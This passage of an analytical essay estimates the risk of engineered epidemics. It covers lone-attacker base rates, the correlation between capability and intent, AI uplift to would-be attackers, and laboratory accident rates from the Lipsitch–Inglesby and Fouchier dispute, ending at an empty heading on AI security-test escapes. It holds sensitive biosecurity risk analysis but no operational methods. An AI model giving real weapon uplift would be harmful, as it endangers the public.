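Even a perfect count of past attempts would give a poor forecast, because rates can change three- to sixfold within a few decades. Jihadist attacks in the West more than tripled in the 2010s, and Righetti notes that half of them came from people inspired by a movement but unconnected to any group. The rate of serial killing in the United States fell from about 0.3 per million adults a year in the 1980s to 0.05 in the early 2010s. These changes are still much smaller than the disagreement between reference classes.

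Attacks can also inspire other attacks. Some studies have found that news coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to more of them. If epidemic terrorism worked the same way, one well-publicised attempt could set off a cluster of others. No terrorist has ever succeeded with a contagious agent, so today's rate of attempts doesn't include any imitation of a successful attack.

COVID-19 showed what a new virus can do, but Righetti cites research suggesting that the pandemic did not make biological weapons more prominent in the thinking of Islamic State or al-Qaeda. The 2022 Combating Terrorism Center article predicted more interest in such weapons among apocalyptic cults and other groups that want to remake the whole world, and less among everyone else. This prediction was based on judgement, and the article allowed that the effect on a future cult might take decades to appear.

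New grievances may matter more than new examples. The Combating Terrorism Center (2026) notes that political violence has often accompanied technological change, from the Luddites who broke machines in 1811 to Kaczynski's 17-year bombing campaign. It expects grievances about AI to motivate some people whom counterterrorism agencies do not currently watch. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which the wish to destroy humanity spreads, partly among people who would like AI to replace humans, but it does not estimate how many people would have that wish.

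Torres expects environmental decline to produce more eco-terrorists and more apocalyptic movements, and cites a 2010 poll in which 41% of Americans said Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050. Almost none of those people have attacked anyone, so the poll mainly shows that apocalyptic belief is only weakly linked to violence.

### Whether easier weapons create attackers

All the historical rates come from a period when making a virus was very hard. Somebody who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than somebody who expects three months and a 20% chance. For this reason, in the scenario where AI gives substantial help, Righetti doubles the rate of attempts for STEM graduates and for others, to 0.06 and 0.02 per million person-years, but leaves the rate for PhDs at 0.3. The doubling is a guess. In the same scenario, STEM graduates' chance of success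 in the laboratory rises elevenfold, so he expects intent to respond much less than capability.

Some extra attempts would come from people who are already violent and would switch weapons. START's data offer some support for this, because some plotters abandoned CBRN weapons for conventional ones, and fewer would do so if CBRN weapons became easier to make. The United States has had just under four public mass shootings a year. If one in ten of the attackers had chosen a virus, there would have been about one attempt every two or three years. That is only 0.0015 attempts per million adults a year, well below Righetti's present rates, but it would be very dangerous if each attempt had a good chance of succeeding.

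Other attempts might come from people who are not violent now. Torres argues that some types, including extreme negative utilitarians, become a threat only once the means are widely available. Torres thinks the two teenagers who carried out the 1999 Columbine school shooting would plausibly have pressed the doomsday button, which is an extreme case of easy means. Nobody can check that, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. As an attack takes less work, more of the people who would do no more than press a button would attempt it. Past rates count only people who were prepared to do the work, so they would then understate future rates.

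In an essay quoted by Transformer, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that there are "potentially a large number" of malicious but otherwise average people, and that if killing millions became easy, one of them would eventually do it. By contrast, David Manheim, who founded a research organisation concerned with humanity's long-term survival, observes that there is remarkably little terrorism of any kind. He says most people don't want to do it, and "they're busy."

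Guns provide a partial test of whether easier means lead to more attempts, since they are easy to use and many Americans can get one. Public mass shootings are very rare, at 0.015 per million adults a year, which supports Manheim. Yet Righetti cites research that puts the American rate of mass shootings at four to six times that of the rest of the world. Access to guns may be part of the reason, although the United States differs from other countries in many other ways. If access explained most of the gap, easier means would raise the rate of attempts several-fold, more than the doubling Righetti assumes. Better tools would not remove the deterrents that an epidemic kills at random and could reach the attacker's own family.

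## Where capability and intent meet

Multiplying the number of capable people by the average rate of intent gives the right answer only if capable people are as likely as everyone else to want an attack. The expected number of capable attackers in a year is really

population × P(capable) × P(intent | capable)

where the last term is the chance that a capable person forms the intent that year. Most evidence about intent comes from the general population, including its mass shooters and extremists, and hardly any of those people could have made a virus.

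### A worked example

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, 1,000 are capable of an attack and 10 people a year form the intent to carry one out. If capability and intent are unrelated, a capable person has the same one-in-a-million chance as anyone else of forming the intent in a given year, so the country can expect 0.001 capable attackers a year. If capable people are a tenth as likely as the average person to form the intent, the figure is 0.0001, and if they are ten times as likely, it is 0.01.

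If a new technology makes a random 10% of the population capable, then on average one of the ten people who form the intent each year will be capable, whatever the original thousand experts were like.

| Experts' inclination compared with the average | Capable attackers a year before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower | 0.0001 | About 1 | About 10,000-fold |
| The same | 0.001 | About 1 | About 1,000-fold |
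| Ten times higher | 0.01 | About 1 | About 100-fold |

The correlation between capability and intent determines how much risk the country used to face, but has almost no effect on how much it faces later. The government could not have learned the correlation from its own history, because fifty years without a capable attacker would be more likely than not in all three cases, with a probability of 99.5% in the first, 95% in the second and 61% in the third.

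The calculation assumes that the technology reaches people at random. If it mainly helps people who already have some training, and they share the experts' reluctance, it will reach fewer of the ten. AI companies try to get a similar effect by refusing to help users who seem to want a weapon. A safeguard that stopped nine in ten would-be attackers would cut the figure from 1 a year to 0.1. But people who want to attack have more reason than most to seek the technology out, and if all ten got it, the figure would be 10.

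### The correlation in Righetti's estimates

Righetti's central figures assume a strong positive correlation, because he gives people with wet-lab PhDs thirty times the rate of intent of people without science degrees. Multiplying each group's capable people by its own rate of intent, first for today and then for his scenario in which AI gives substantial help, produces these totals:

| Group | Capable attackers a year now | With substantial help from AI |
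|---|---|---|
| Wet-lab biology PhDs | 0.0059 | 0.012 |
| STEM graduates | 0.0016 | 0.034 |
| Others | 0.0003 | 0.010 |
| Total | 0.0077 | 0.056 |

If he had applied the average rate for all three groups, about 0.012 per million, to everyone, the present total would be 0.0012, less than a sixth of his figure. PhDs account for about three-quarters of his present total but only a fifth of the total with AI.

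If PhDs were instead ten times less inclined to attack than the average person, the present total of capable attackers would fall to 0.0018 a year, while the total with AI would fall only to 0.045. AI would then multiply the number of capable attackers by about 24, compared with about seven on Righetti's own figures. Most of his present estimate therefore depends on how willing about 150,000 people are to attack, though none of them is known to have done so.

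### From Joy to Amodei

The worry that technology could give destructive people the means they lack is older than modern AI. The Register (2000) reported on an essay in *Wired* by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics more than twentieth-century weapons. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy expected the new technologies to require none of these, which would lead to "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

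In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei quotes Joy's argument about access to the means and adds a point about personality. Somebody able to release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined character and a lot to lose, so ability and motive may be negatively correlated. He accepts that there are exceptions, such as Ivins and the mathematician Kaczynski. He thinks such people are rare, but also hard to catch because they are capable. He writes that AI "will break the correlation between ability and motive" by giving a disturbed loner the abilities of a virologist.

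Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that violent people may not use the help even if it works. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not fit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have. It would also take months, and most disturbed loners may not have the patience.

He replies that this is "very flimsy protection to rely on". Motives can change, and some ideological terrorists are patient, as the hijackers of 11 September were. Even if the motive is very rare, a single case is enough. He would bet against an attack as soon as the means became widespread, but he thinks that if millions of people had access for a few years, there would be a serious risk of a major attack.

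The objection about patience is stronger than Amodei allows. AI can supply a virologist's knowledge but not the willingness to work alone for months, and on Righetti's curve half of those who work for one month give up by the end of the second. The patient terrorists Amodei cites in reply mostly belong to organisations with political aims, which have their own reasons to avoid contagion. So some of the negative correlation would remain unless AI also made the job much shorter. It is also unclear how much AI has raised ability so far. Amodei thinks that by mid-2025 it was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, but Active Site's trial that summer found no clear benefit for novices in the laboratory.

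There is little direct evidence that experts are less inclined to attack. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports the views of scientists from more than 30 academic institutes in Switzerland, most of whom thought the risk of misuse very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. Only one had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse. But if Righetti's rate of 0.3 attempts per million PhDs a year were correct, a group of that size would almost certainly know of no attempt to start an epidemic, so their experience is compatible with both his view and Amodei's.

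### Why capable people might be more inclined

An insider already has training, materials and a legitimate reason to handle them, as the chief suspect in the anthrax letters did. Trained people are also more likely to think of using a virus and to expect it to work, so Righetti assigns PhDs a higher rate of intent.

Others might acquire the skill because they intend to use it. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives the extreme case of a person who learns a civilization-ending technique in order to use it, and whose chance of using it is therefore 100%. One such student would add more risk than a great many ordinary experts, since at Righetti's rate it would take more than three million biologists with PhDs to produce one attempt a year.

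Amodei and Righetti may disagree less than their opposite correlations suggest, because they mean different things by intent. Amodei mainly discusses the wish to kill large numbers of people, which could well be rarer among successful scientists. Righetti counts only people who put in a month of serious work, and trained people with the wish may be much more likely to start that work than untrained people with the same wish. If one scientist in ten million wanted an epidemic, compared with one in a million other adults, scientists would still make more attempts per head as long as those with the wish were more than ten times as likely to act on it as other adults with the wish.

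AI could weaken both relationships by giving capability to people who already have the intent and by persuading more of them that the work is worth starting. Righetti doubles the rate for people without PhDs to try to account for the second effect.

### Few strong actors or many weak ones

Individuals, groups and states can all attack. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, compare them using one risk chain, a series of steps that an actor must complete to cause a biological disaster. They assume that actors' power, roughly their skill and resources, follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. An actor's chance of completing a step follows an S-shaped curve that is close to zero for the weakest actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near one for the strongest.

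If an actor of power x has a chance s(x) of completing each step, the chance of completing N equally difficult steps is s(x)ᴺ. When all actors are equally willing to try, the expected number of successes by actors of that power is proportional to

x⁻ᵃ × s(x)ᴺ

where a is a positive number that sets how quickly actors become rarer as their power increases. The first factor favours weak actors because there are so many of them, and the second favours strong actors, increasingly so as the chain gets longer.

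A simplified example with invented numbers shows how quickly the balance can change. Suppose 10 strong actors and 100,000 weak actors each try once. Strong actors have a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, and weak actors have a 20% chance.

| Steps in the chain | Successes by strong actors | Successes by weak actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| 6 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 55% |
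| 3 | 7.3 | 800 | 99% |

Cutting the chain from ten steps to three roughly doubles the strong actors' successes and multiplies the weak actors' successes by nearly 80,000. An AI model or a commercial service that takes over some of the steps would therefore help weak actors most. Differences in intent could offset this, but with three steps, strong actors would have to be over a hundred times as willing to try as weak actors to account for half of the successes.

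The example also assumes all weak actors are equally weak. Suppose instead that 100 of them, one in a thousand, are as capable as the strong actors. Even with ten steps, those 100 would produce about 35 successes on average, ten times as many as the strong actors. An analyst who assigns everyone in a large group the group's average chance at each step could badly underestimate how many would complete a long chain of steps.

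### Montague's reply

The steps in a real project are not equally hard, and Sandberg and Nelson note that the hardest one most limits what an actor can achieve. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague argues that testing how a new biological agent would spread outside a laboratory is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. Developers would have to repeat this testing as they changed the design, at great expense. Montague thinks AI would not remove the obstacle, because it would still lack the necessary real-world data.

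A single very hard step can reverse the result for a short chain. If the last step in the three-step example has a 10% chance of success for strong actors and a one-in-a-million chance for weak ones, the expected number of successes is 0.81 for the strong actors and 0.004 for the weak ones. On this view, making the easier steps even easier would add very little danger.

Montague concludes that lone individuals and very small groups could not develop a new contagious agent, and that states could but mostly have easier ways to make war. This leaves ideological organisations large enough to pay for the work and small enough to escape notice. Montague's two examples, Aum Shinrikyo and the Rajneeshees, are awkward choices because neither developed such an agent.

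In the reply, Montague also misdescribes Sandberg and Nelson's work by saying they argued that weak actors as a class pose most of the danger. Sandberg and Nelson write in their abstract that a highly powered actor would be the likely perpetrator, but that weaker actors can become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls. Montague's argument is better read as a reason why the number of steps may matter less than they suggest.

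It also applies to fewer attacks than its conclusion implies. Montague writes about new agents that could cause a global catastrophe, and expects a known agent to do less harm because doctors and governments would already know how to respond. Righetti's laboratory estimates are for making a well-studied virus, and he counts any epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. A lone attacker who couldn't cause the disaster Montague describes might therefore still cause the one Righetti is estimating. The claim that the step is up to tens of millions of times harder is also a judgement unsupported by measurements.

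### Do lone individuals get too much attention?

Some specialists think that worry about amateurs in garages has distracted people from more capable attackers. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) calls it a "myth" that do-it-yourself biology could supply terrorists with knowledge, tools and equipment. It traces the idea to a 2003 article that said home molecular laboratories were "not far off" and a 2008 article that imagined almost anybody creating new organisms in a garage. In another widely cited article, the weapons expert Jonathan Tucker expected the tools to be sold as commercial kits.

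The first two forecasts are now about twenty years old, and no amateur has carried out the kind of attack they led people to fear. This is a reason to distrust similar forecasts about AI, but not a decisive one, because the earlier forecasts were mainly about cheaper tools, and AI could also reduce the need for an experienced teacher.

Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on conversations with biosecurity professionals who have decades of laboratory experience. It lists access to facilities among the reasons biological weapons are rare, and argues that public discussion underplays such factors. It accepts that AI makes some steps easier, such as understanding published research. But even a person with both the knowledge and the motive needs somewhere to work, which an insider usually has and a novice using AI does not.

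*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view. It attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technical limits and argues that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. The historical record cannot settle this disagreement, because attacks would be rare whether people lacked the means or the motive.

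The answer affects where governments should spend money. If poorly resourced attackers are the main danger, as the forum post supposes, it makes sense to screen orders for synthetic DNA and improve safeguards on AI models. Montague thinks that such controls achieve little, because any organisation rich enough to develop a new agent could get around them, and that they slow the researchers who would develop countermeasures. Both recommend more intelligence work, but Montague would look for traces of a large research programme, which would not help to find one person working alone.

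States are harder to fit into either view. They have by far the most capability, and the Soviet Union built an enormous biological arsenal, so Montague's expectation that states will broadly avoid these weapons is open to some doubt. The published calculations may focus on individuals because governments are few enough to study one at a time, and this focus does not mean that individuals are the larger risk.

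### The overlap over centuries

A very small overlap can still produce a catastrophe if it lasts long enough. Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, modelled a civilization in which E people or organisations have the means to end it, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year. If they act independently, the chance that the civilization survives for y years is

(1 − P)^(E × y)

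Setting the survival probability to one-half gives a median survival time of about 0.7/(E × P) years. Ten times as many capable people would cut the median to a tenth, unless each of them became a tenth as likely to act.

If a million capable people each have a one-in-a-billion chance of acting in a given year, the median time until civilization ends is 700 years. The median is the same for 10,000 people who each have a one-in-ten-million chance. In both cases, there is a 1% chance that civilization ends within the first ten years. If the number of capable people (E) grows by 1% a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

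Sotos used PubMed, a database of medical research, to estimate how many people might become capable of ending civilization. Between 2008 and 2015, about 1.56 million author names appeared on papers indexed under "genetic techniques", and roughly 180,000 of them appeared on at least five. These counts indicate how many people might be able to use a dangerous new technique if somebody discovered one that needed only ordinary skills. Sotos does not suggest that these people could end civilization today, and he notes that far fewer people engineer organisms.

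The basic model gives everyone the same P, which leaves out any correlation between capability and intent. Sotos also allows for subgroups with their own values, in which case E × P becomes the sum of the groups' products. Added up this way, Righetti's figures imply a median wait of about 90 years for the first capable attacker, or 12 years with substantial help from AI. But Righetti expects only about one released virus in five to kill more than 10,000 people, whereas every use in Sotos's model ends civilization.

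Sotos also states that letting P vary around its average would only shorten the survival time. That is correct for differences between people, but an analyst's uncertainty about the average raises the chance of surviving a long period, as it does for any uncertain annual risk.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He expects that many cities would have been destroyed, because in any large population a few people would choose to destroy one. "Apocalyptic residual" is his term for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, and the danger comes from those among them who have the means. He hypothesizes that some level of technology would make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless governments became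 far better at preventing it, but he considers it an open question whether this is true.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would destroy a city if they could and that nothing would deter them. Kallenborn and Ackerman's "handful" is about a thousand times smaller, but it refers to people who want to exterminate humanity, and neither figure is based on measurement.

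Reducing the number of such people might help less than one would expect. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would cut the risk from very easy weapons by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with a future technology, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of potential attackers prevents devastation only if the number required lies between half the present total and the full total. That interval covers 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is 10% of a range of three orders and 5% of a range of six.

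This is consistent with the simple multiplication, in which halving intent halves the expected number of attackers. Halving that number also roughly halves the annual risk when attacks are rare. But if ten capable attackers are expected each year, halving the number to five lowers the chance of at least one attacker only from 99.995% to 99.3%.

Bostrom therefore turns to much stronger preventive policing to deal with weapons that are very easy to make. He describes a system in which everybody wears cameras and microphones, and calculates that it would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He acknowledges that such powers have serious potential downsides, but the paper mostly leaves them aside.

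Less drastic measures can work while a technology still requires rare skills or equipment. Bostrom suggests that laboratories could screen applicants more closely during the first few years, when only people with particular expertise could misuse a discovery. In the invented country of 10 million, screening that kept nine in ten would-be attackers out of the trained thousand would reduce the expected number of capable attackers from 0.001 to 0.0001 a year. Once a random tenth of the population had the same ability, the number would be about 1 a year with or without screening.

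## Accidents and negligence

A laboratory can start an epidemic even if nobody who works there wants one. To estimate that risk, analysts count everyone who does dangerous work and replace intent with an error rate:

expected deaths a year = laboratories × infections per laboratory-year × chance that an infection spreads × deaths if it spreads

A laboratory-year is one laboratory operating for one year. The staff already have the training and the pathogen, so calculating accident risk per laboratory-year requires no separate estimate of capability. Laboratories also make enough mistakes for researchers to count some of them. The largest disagreements are about the chance that an infection spreads, which is much harder to measure.

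### Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation

In 2014 the US government paused new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) supported the pause and made a rough calculation for work on transmissible avian influenza.

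They began with American laboratories that handle select agents, the pathogens and toxins under the strictest federal rules. Those laboratories reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Simple models put the chance that an infected worker would start a global spread at between 5% and 60%, and a more detailed simulation at 10% to 20%. Using the wider range gives

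0.2% × 5% to 60% ≈ 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year

Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that a new strain would kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected. The upper figure is close to the recorded death rate for H5N1 avian influenza. They calculated an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

In an intermediate step, they put the toll of a pandemic at 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but the 2 million looks like a misprint. Their inputs and a population of 7 billion give 17 million to 1.6 billion, and their figure of 2,000 expected deaths also requires a lower bound of nearly 20 million.

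Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that the estimate might be too high because vaccines and drugs might protect the staff, most such work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, and a virus that spreads between laboratory animals may not spread between people. The estimate might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other biosafety levels, and some countries have weaker standards than the United States.

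### Fouchier's much lower estimate

Ron Fouchier is a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, where his group studies how influenza spreads between ferrets. In 2015 Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same American records and calculated that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to someone else less than once every 33 billion years. The top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is about 40 million times higher. These are the adjustments that make up the difference:

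| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he uses "fewer than one" instead of four | 4 | American records, 2004–2010 |
| Ten people have access to his laboratory, against an American average of 34 | 3.4 | American records and his own staff numbers |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
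| Vaccination of staff | 2.9 | Studies of the general population |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | Studies of influenza infection |
| Vaccinated and treated people shed less virus | 100 | Assumption that cites earlier studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | At most one contact instead of about 100 |
| The virus has adapted to ferrets | 2 | Assumption |

The first five adjustments make an infection about 2,000 times less likely, and the last three make onward spread 20,000 times less likely. Without the factor of 10 and the two factors of 100, the estimates would differ by a factor of about 400 instead of 40 million.

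Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called the factor of 10 arbitrary and disputed most of the others. They pointed out that a record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years does not establish a rate near zero. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate as high as 0.15% per laboratory-year, slightly below their original 0.2%. They also argued that Fouchier had counted some protections twice, because many of the workers in the American data already had vaccines and prompt treatment. From clinical studies, they estimated that vaccination and drugs would reduce the virus a person spreads by a factor of five to eight, not 100.

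Lipsitch and Inglesby's most damaging objection is that the precautions can fail together. Quarantine and drugs help only if somebody notices the exposure. If staff missed one infection in ten, those two measures could cut the overall risk at most tenfold, even if they worked perfectly in the other nine cases. Fouchier's factors for them imply a 500-fold reduction. They also cited three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which staff moved dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory, beyond the protection of its safeguards, because they thought it was harmless or did not know it was contaminated.

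The two sides also measure exposure differently. Fouchier divides infections by the number of people authorized to enter a laboratory, some of whom may rarely do so. On that basis, the four American infections come to about 0.006% per person-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby prefer records from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, with three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker-year. Even before any assumptions about safety measures, the second rate is roughly 170 times the first.

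Fouchier is right that an average across many laboratories is a poor guide to one with unusually strict precautions. But his argument that ferret-adapted viruses are less dangerous to people weakens the case for making them. Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that if only a quarter of such viruses were dangerous to humans, the risk would be a quarter as large, but three in four of the warnings health agencies drew from the experiments would be false.

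### Klotz's calculation

Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, calculates the risk when many laboratories do the same work, using the usual formula for at least one event over several years but replacing years with laboratory-years. For 30 laboratories over ten years, the chance that at least one infection gets into the community is 45% at the American rate of 0.2% per laboratory-year, and 0.03% at Fouchier's rate of one in a million. Klotz then assumes a 10% chance that such an infection starts a pandemic, and that the pandemic kills 140 million people. Even at Fouchier's rate, this comes to 4,200 expected deaths, or 14 per laboratory-year. Klotz argues that no ethics board would approve a study on human subjects with that expected toll.

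Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, answers that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories do this work, all with rigorous precautions. The number of laboratories changes the total deaths but not the 14 deaths per laboratory-year. His objection to the 10% chance of a pandemic matters far more, because replacing that figure with 0.003%, the top of his own range, cuts the 14 deaths to 0.004. He conceded that his factor of 10 needs further analysis, that vaccines are not readily available for some of the strains, and that biosafety measures cannot stop someone from deliberately removing a virus.

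### Gryphon's assessment

During the funding pause, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired Gryphon Scientific, a research firm, to assess the risks and benefits independently. Casagrande's January 2016 presentation, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, described an eight-month study of how much the experiments changed the risk compared with work on natural strains. Because the study measured relative risk, it could not show whether Fouchier's absolute estimate was more accurate than Lipsitch and Inglesby's.

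NIH had also wanted an absolute figure. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that Gryphon could not supply one because hardly anyone had measured human error in laboratories. Their analysis identified human error as the largest part of the risk. In one set of scenarios, a person was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Gryphon found only one source of error measurements from biological laboratories, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians, so it took most of its error rates from aerospace and nuclear power.

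*A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (Klotz, 2015) examines a rough absolute estimate from Gryphon's draft report. The firm knew of no infections over 20 years in 100 laboratories, most of them working on seasonal influenza. It assumed that three had gone unnoticed or unreported, a rate of 0.15% per laboratory-year, and calculated that the 100 laboratories together might cause a pandemic every 750 to 5,000 years.

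Klotz applied the draft's figures to a more dangerous virus in a more secure laboratory and got about 16 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz believed the true figure could be 50 times higher, because Gryphon's model required an infection to cause a local outbreak before a pandemic could begin.

| Estimate | Infections per laboratory-year | Chance that an infection spreads | Combined chance per laboratory-year |
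|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1 in 500 | 5% to 60% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Klotz, using Gryphon's draft | 1 in 22,000 | 0.4% | 1 in 5.6 million |
| Klotz, using Fouchier's infection rate | 1 in 1 million | 10% | 1 in 10 million |
| Fouchier | Under 1 in 1 million | 0.00025% to 0.003% | Under 1 in 33 billion |

"Spreads" means a pandemic or global spread in the first three rows, but in Fouchier's it means only that the worker infects somebody else, so his estimate is even further from the others than it looks. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, 30 laboratories would have a 0.3% to 3% chance of starting a pandemic each year, compared with Righetti's 0.15% for an epidemic started by lone attackers. On any of the other estimates, the risk from those laboratories would be at least hundreds of times smaller than Righetti's figure.

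### What the accident record contains

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 incidents involving pathogens that could be used as weapons or that need similar safeguards. A few were deliberate, but most were research accidents. Many of these accidents infected one person or nobody, and the list includes livestock diseases, so 71 is not a count of near-pandemics. The list also has small errors, such as classing smallpox as a bacterium.

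Some of the accidents spread disease outside the laboratory. In 2004 two researchers at a Beijing institute caught SARS, and the virus spread to between six and eleven other people, according to different reports. One researcher's mother died. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British research site, probably through leaking pipes, and reached four farm sites.

The deadliest laboratory accident on the list is the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979. Workers at the Soviet weapons plant had removed a filter for cleaning, and production continued without it because of a miscommunication. Manheim and Lewis put the toll at more than 100 deaths, citing a memoir by Ken Alibek, a former leader of the Soviet programme. The accident shows that a simple mistake at a large plant can kill many people, but the plant produced anthrax for missiles, so it is a poor guide to the risk at research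 laboratories.

The 1977 influenza epidemic is more relevant to pandemic risk, but its origin is disputed. A strain that had circulated around 1950 reappeared and infected millions of people, though many people over 20 had some immunity. Manheim and Lewis are nearly certain that human action introduced the virus, through a laboratory accident, a live vaccine trial or deliberate release. Fouchier says that nobody knows what happened, and that laboratories then had much weaker containment, so the case does not show that a virus can escape from a modern laboratory.

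If the release was an accident, accidents have caused at least one global epidemic in about 50 years, while terrorists have caused none. One event in 50 years suggests a rate of 2% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 11%. We cannot estimate an infection rate per laboratory-year from this case, because the release may have come from a vaccine trial, which is a different kind of exposure. The origin of COVID-19 is also disputed, and the count would rise to two if that virus came from a laboratory.

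Reviews of laboratory-acquired infections contain many more cases but do not show a clear trend. Manheim and Lewis report that Harding and Byers found 143 cases of brucellosis, a bacterial disease, between 1979 and 2004, and 235 more by 2015. Over the same periods, SARS cases fell from six to none. Fewer than 10% of the bacterial infections in the later period came from research laboratories, compared with 67% of the viral ones. The rise in brucellosis is therefore weak evidence about the safety of research on viruses.

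### Why accidents go unreported

Workers may not report accidents for fear of blame, laboratories for fear of losing money, and governments to avoid embarrassment. Some infections cause no symptoms, and a researcher who catches influenza at work may assume it came from a relative. Only three of the 71 incidents that Manheim and Lewis found had appeared in a 2019 review of medical papers.

In an anonymous survey in Belgium, staff reported between 74 and 95 laboratory infections from 2007 to 2012, including 19 to 26 with pathogens in the second-highest risk class. Public reports had mentioned three infections, none in that class. The survey suggests that official counts can miss most infections, but it cannot directly correct Lipsitch and Inglesby's rate because it covered hospital laboratories as well as research laboratories.

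Since 2008, American laboratories that handle select agents have reported hundreds of possible releases a year, about 1% of which led to an infection. Manheim and Lewis think better reporting explains the increase in reports, and that the true number of incidents has stayed level or fallen.

Canada requires more reporting than most countries. More than 1,000 licensed facilities must report exposures to a federal system that began in December 2015, according to *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 928 reported events and 361 confirmed exposures between 2016 and 2022. That is roughly one confirmed exposure a year for every 20 facilities. This rate is not comparable with the American 0.2%, because most exposures do not cause an infection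 and the Canadian rules also cover fairly mild pathogens.

Ritterson and Casagrande want the United States to collect reports of biosafety near misses without punishing the people who report them, as aviation does. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people, weeks after another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same danger. The other airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the rest of the industry. The government then set up a no-fault reporting system, and the accident rate later fell to about a third of its early-1970s level, though safer aircraft and better training may also have contributed. Ritterson and Casagrande estimate that $5 million a year would pay for substantial progress on biosafety research and tracking.

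A useful rule would also require laboratories to report hours worked at each biosafety level. Without those hours, even a complete count of infections could not resolve the 170-fold difference between the two American rates. Laboratories should also report whether the worker noticed the exposure at the time, because the effect of quarantine and drugs depends on it.

### New American rules

In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to pause or review funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. A broader policy followed in July 2026. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy ends federal support for such research and creates a government board to review proposals. It was due to take effect in mid-November. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains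 that earlier rules covered a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones depend on the likely consequences of the work.

Lipsitch, who supports tighter rules, thinks the policy's wording could make it too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). About half of the 40 projects that agencies halted in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and they remain on hold. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting useful work.

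Researchers must now assess the risks and benefits of potentially dangerous work before they apply for funding. But when Fouchier and his critics made such assessments from the same seven years of records, their estimates differed by a factor of millions. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) mentions stronger reporting requirements, which would help most if they covered near misses and led to published totals. The policy does not yet cover privately funded research, so some of the risk could move to laboratories with less federal oversight.

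### Escapes from AI security tests

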